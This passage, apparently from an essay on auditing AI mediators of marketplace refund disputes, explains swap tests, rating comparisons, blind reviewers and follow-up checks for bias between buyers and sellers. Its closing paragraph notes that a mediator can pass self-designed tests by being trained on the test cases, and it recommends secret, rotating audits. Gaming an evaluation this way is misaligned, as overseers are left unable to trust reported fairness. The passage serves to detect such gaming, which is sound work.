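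Swapping positions takes more thought, because buyers and sellers have different obligations. Relabelling the buyer as the seller would produce a dispute in which the seller wants his own money back. The operator can instead write each dispute in two versions, one in which a dated copy of the listing supports the buyer and one in which an equally convincing copy supports the seller. An even-handed mediator should give the buyer as much in the first version as it lets the seller keep in the second. The lean towards buyers is then

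(average refund when the evidence favours the buyer + average refund when it favours the seller) / 2 − 50%.

Here are three invented mediators:

| Mediator | Average refund, evidence favours buyer | Average refund, evidence favours seller | Lean towards buyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 90% | 10% | 0 points |
| Q | 95% | 35% | 15 points |
| R | 50% | 50% | 0 points |

Q favours buyers. R has no lean but ignores the evidence, so the operator should also look at the difference between the two columns. The paired test for advice models has a similar weakness, since a model that blames everyone gets a perfect score. Where consumer law lets buyers return online purchases without giving a reason, an accurate mediator will lean towards them, so zero is not always the right target. The operator should work out the expected lean from the law before running the test; otherwise it will be tempted to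 explain away any lean it finds.

A model can also answer the same question differently each time. The operator needs to run each case twice without changing anything and use how often the proposal changes as a baseline. If it changes in 8% of identical repeats and in 11% of the runs with the order reversed, the order probably accounts for only about 3 percentage points.

In a real conversation, the parties respond to the mediator, so swapping their first messages isn't enough. Simulated parties like those in AgentMediation are most useful here. The operator could give the buyer a competing style and the seller an accommodating one in half of the runs, and swap the styles in the other half. If the competing party gets much better terms in both halves, the mediator rewards stubbornness. In practice, this would favour companies that use the mediator often, even though it isn't a bias towards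 buyers or sellers. The operator could test for the effect of writing style in the same way, with one party's account in polished prose and the other's in plain or non-standard English.

### Ratings and silence on each side

Once real people use the mediator, the operator can extend the adjustment for winners and losers by comparing buyers' and sellers' ratings within each outcome. Suppose that after half refunds, buyers rate the mediator 4.2 out of 5 on average and sellers rate it 3.3. The gap doesn't prove that the mediator treats sellers badly, because sellers may rate more harshly or dislike half refunds more.

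It helps to compare the ratings with those of another mediator, such as the previous version. If buyers gave that version 4.2 and sellers gave it 3.8 after the same outcome, the gap was 0.4 points and has since grown by 0.5. The kinds of sellers or disputes may have changed, so the operator should ideally assign cases to the two versions at random. If the new version still has the larger gap, something in it annoys sellers, and the transcripts may show what. Perhaps it asks them more leading questions or restates their words less accurately.

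Like any adjustment for outcome, this test can't detect a courteous mediator that gives too many refunds. The swap test is much better at finding that fault.

Besides reporting response rates for each side and outcome, the operator should count people who leave before the end. If 20% of sellers abandon the conversation before the first proposal and only 5% of buyers do, the mediator may be putting sellers off, and a survey sent after settlement won't reach them. Equal response rates are reassuring, but the people who reply may still not represent their side. If 30% of each side reply, the buyers might be typical customers and the sellers mostly large companies with staff to fill in forms.

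### Outsiders and later events

Outside reviewers can notice unfair terms that satisfied parties miss. The operator should give them a random sample of cases and hide whatever could prejudice them, such as the parties' names, who pays for the mediator and who is a regular customer. Reviewers reading a refund dispute will realise which party is the buyer, but they can judge some parts of it blind. For example, the operator can show them the mediator's messages to one party, with identifying details removed, and ask how respectful and pressing the messages are. The operator sorts the answers by whether the messages went to a buyer or a seller only after the reviewers have finished.

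To judge the terms, the reviewers should read the evidence and write down the range of settlements they consider reasonable before they see the mediator's proposal, so that the proposal doesn't influence them. Suppose they find that the proposals favoured the buyer in 60 of 100 cases and the seller in 40. An even-handed mediator would produce a split at least this uneven about 6% of the time by chance, so the operator should review more cases before drawing a conclusion. The same proportions in 400 cases would be very unlikely to arise by chance.

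At least two people should judge each case separately, since the experts who judged satisfaction in AgentMediation often disagreed. Specific questions, such as whether the mediator asked both sides for documents, should produce more agreement than a general question about fairness. A text-analysis model can help with larger samples, as it did when the Habermas Machine's developers measured the influence of dissenters. But the model may share the mediator's biases, particularly if the same company made both.

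In the last test, weeks or months later, the operator checks whether the seller paid, whether the buyer returned the jersey, and whether either of them reopened the dispute or took it elsewhere. If sellers break far more agreements than buyers, the mediator may be pushing sellers into promises they don't accept or can't keep. But a marketplace that takes refunds directly from sellers' accounts will record perfect compliance from sellers even if the terms are unfair.

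A party who gives in easily may also stick to a bad agreement. In AgentMediation, accommodating parties had the lowest estimated risk of a lawsuit but were less satisfied than collaborating ones. An operator that judged its mediator only by whether agreements lasted would therefore have a reason to encourage parties to give in. Asking people at the same follow-up whether they would accept the same terms again could reveal some of these bad agreements, though people who were intimidated may still be reluctant to answer.

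An operator that designs and marks its own tests can pass them without treating anyone more fairly, for instance by training the mediator on the test cases. An outside auditor should keep some test disputes secret from the operator, change them regularly, and rerun them whenever the operator changes the model or its instructions. A company that can replace an inconvenient auditor has the same influence over it as a brokerage firm has over an arbitrator who wants more work. So in a marketplace where sellers pay the fees, consumer groups and small sellers should both have a say in choosing the auditor.
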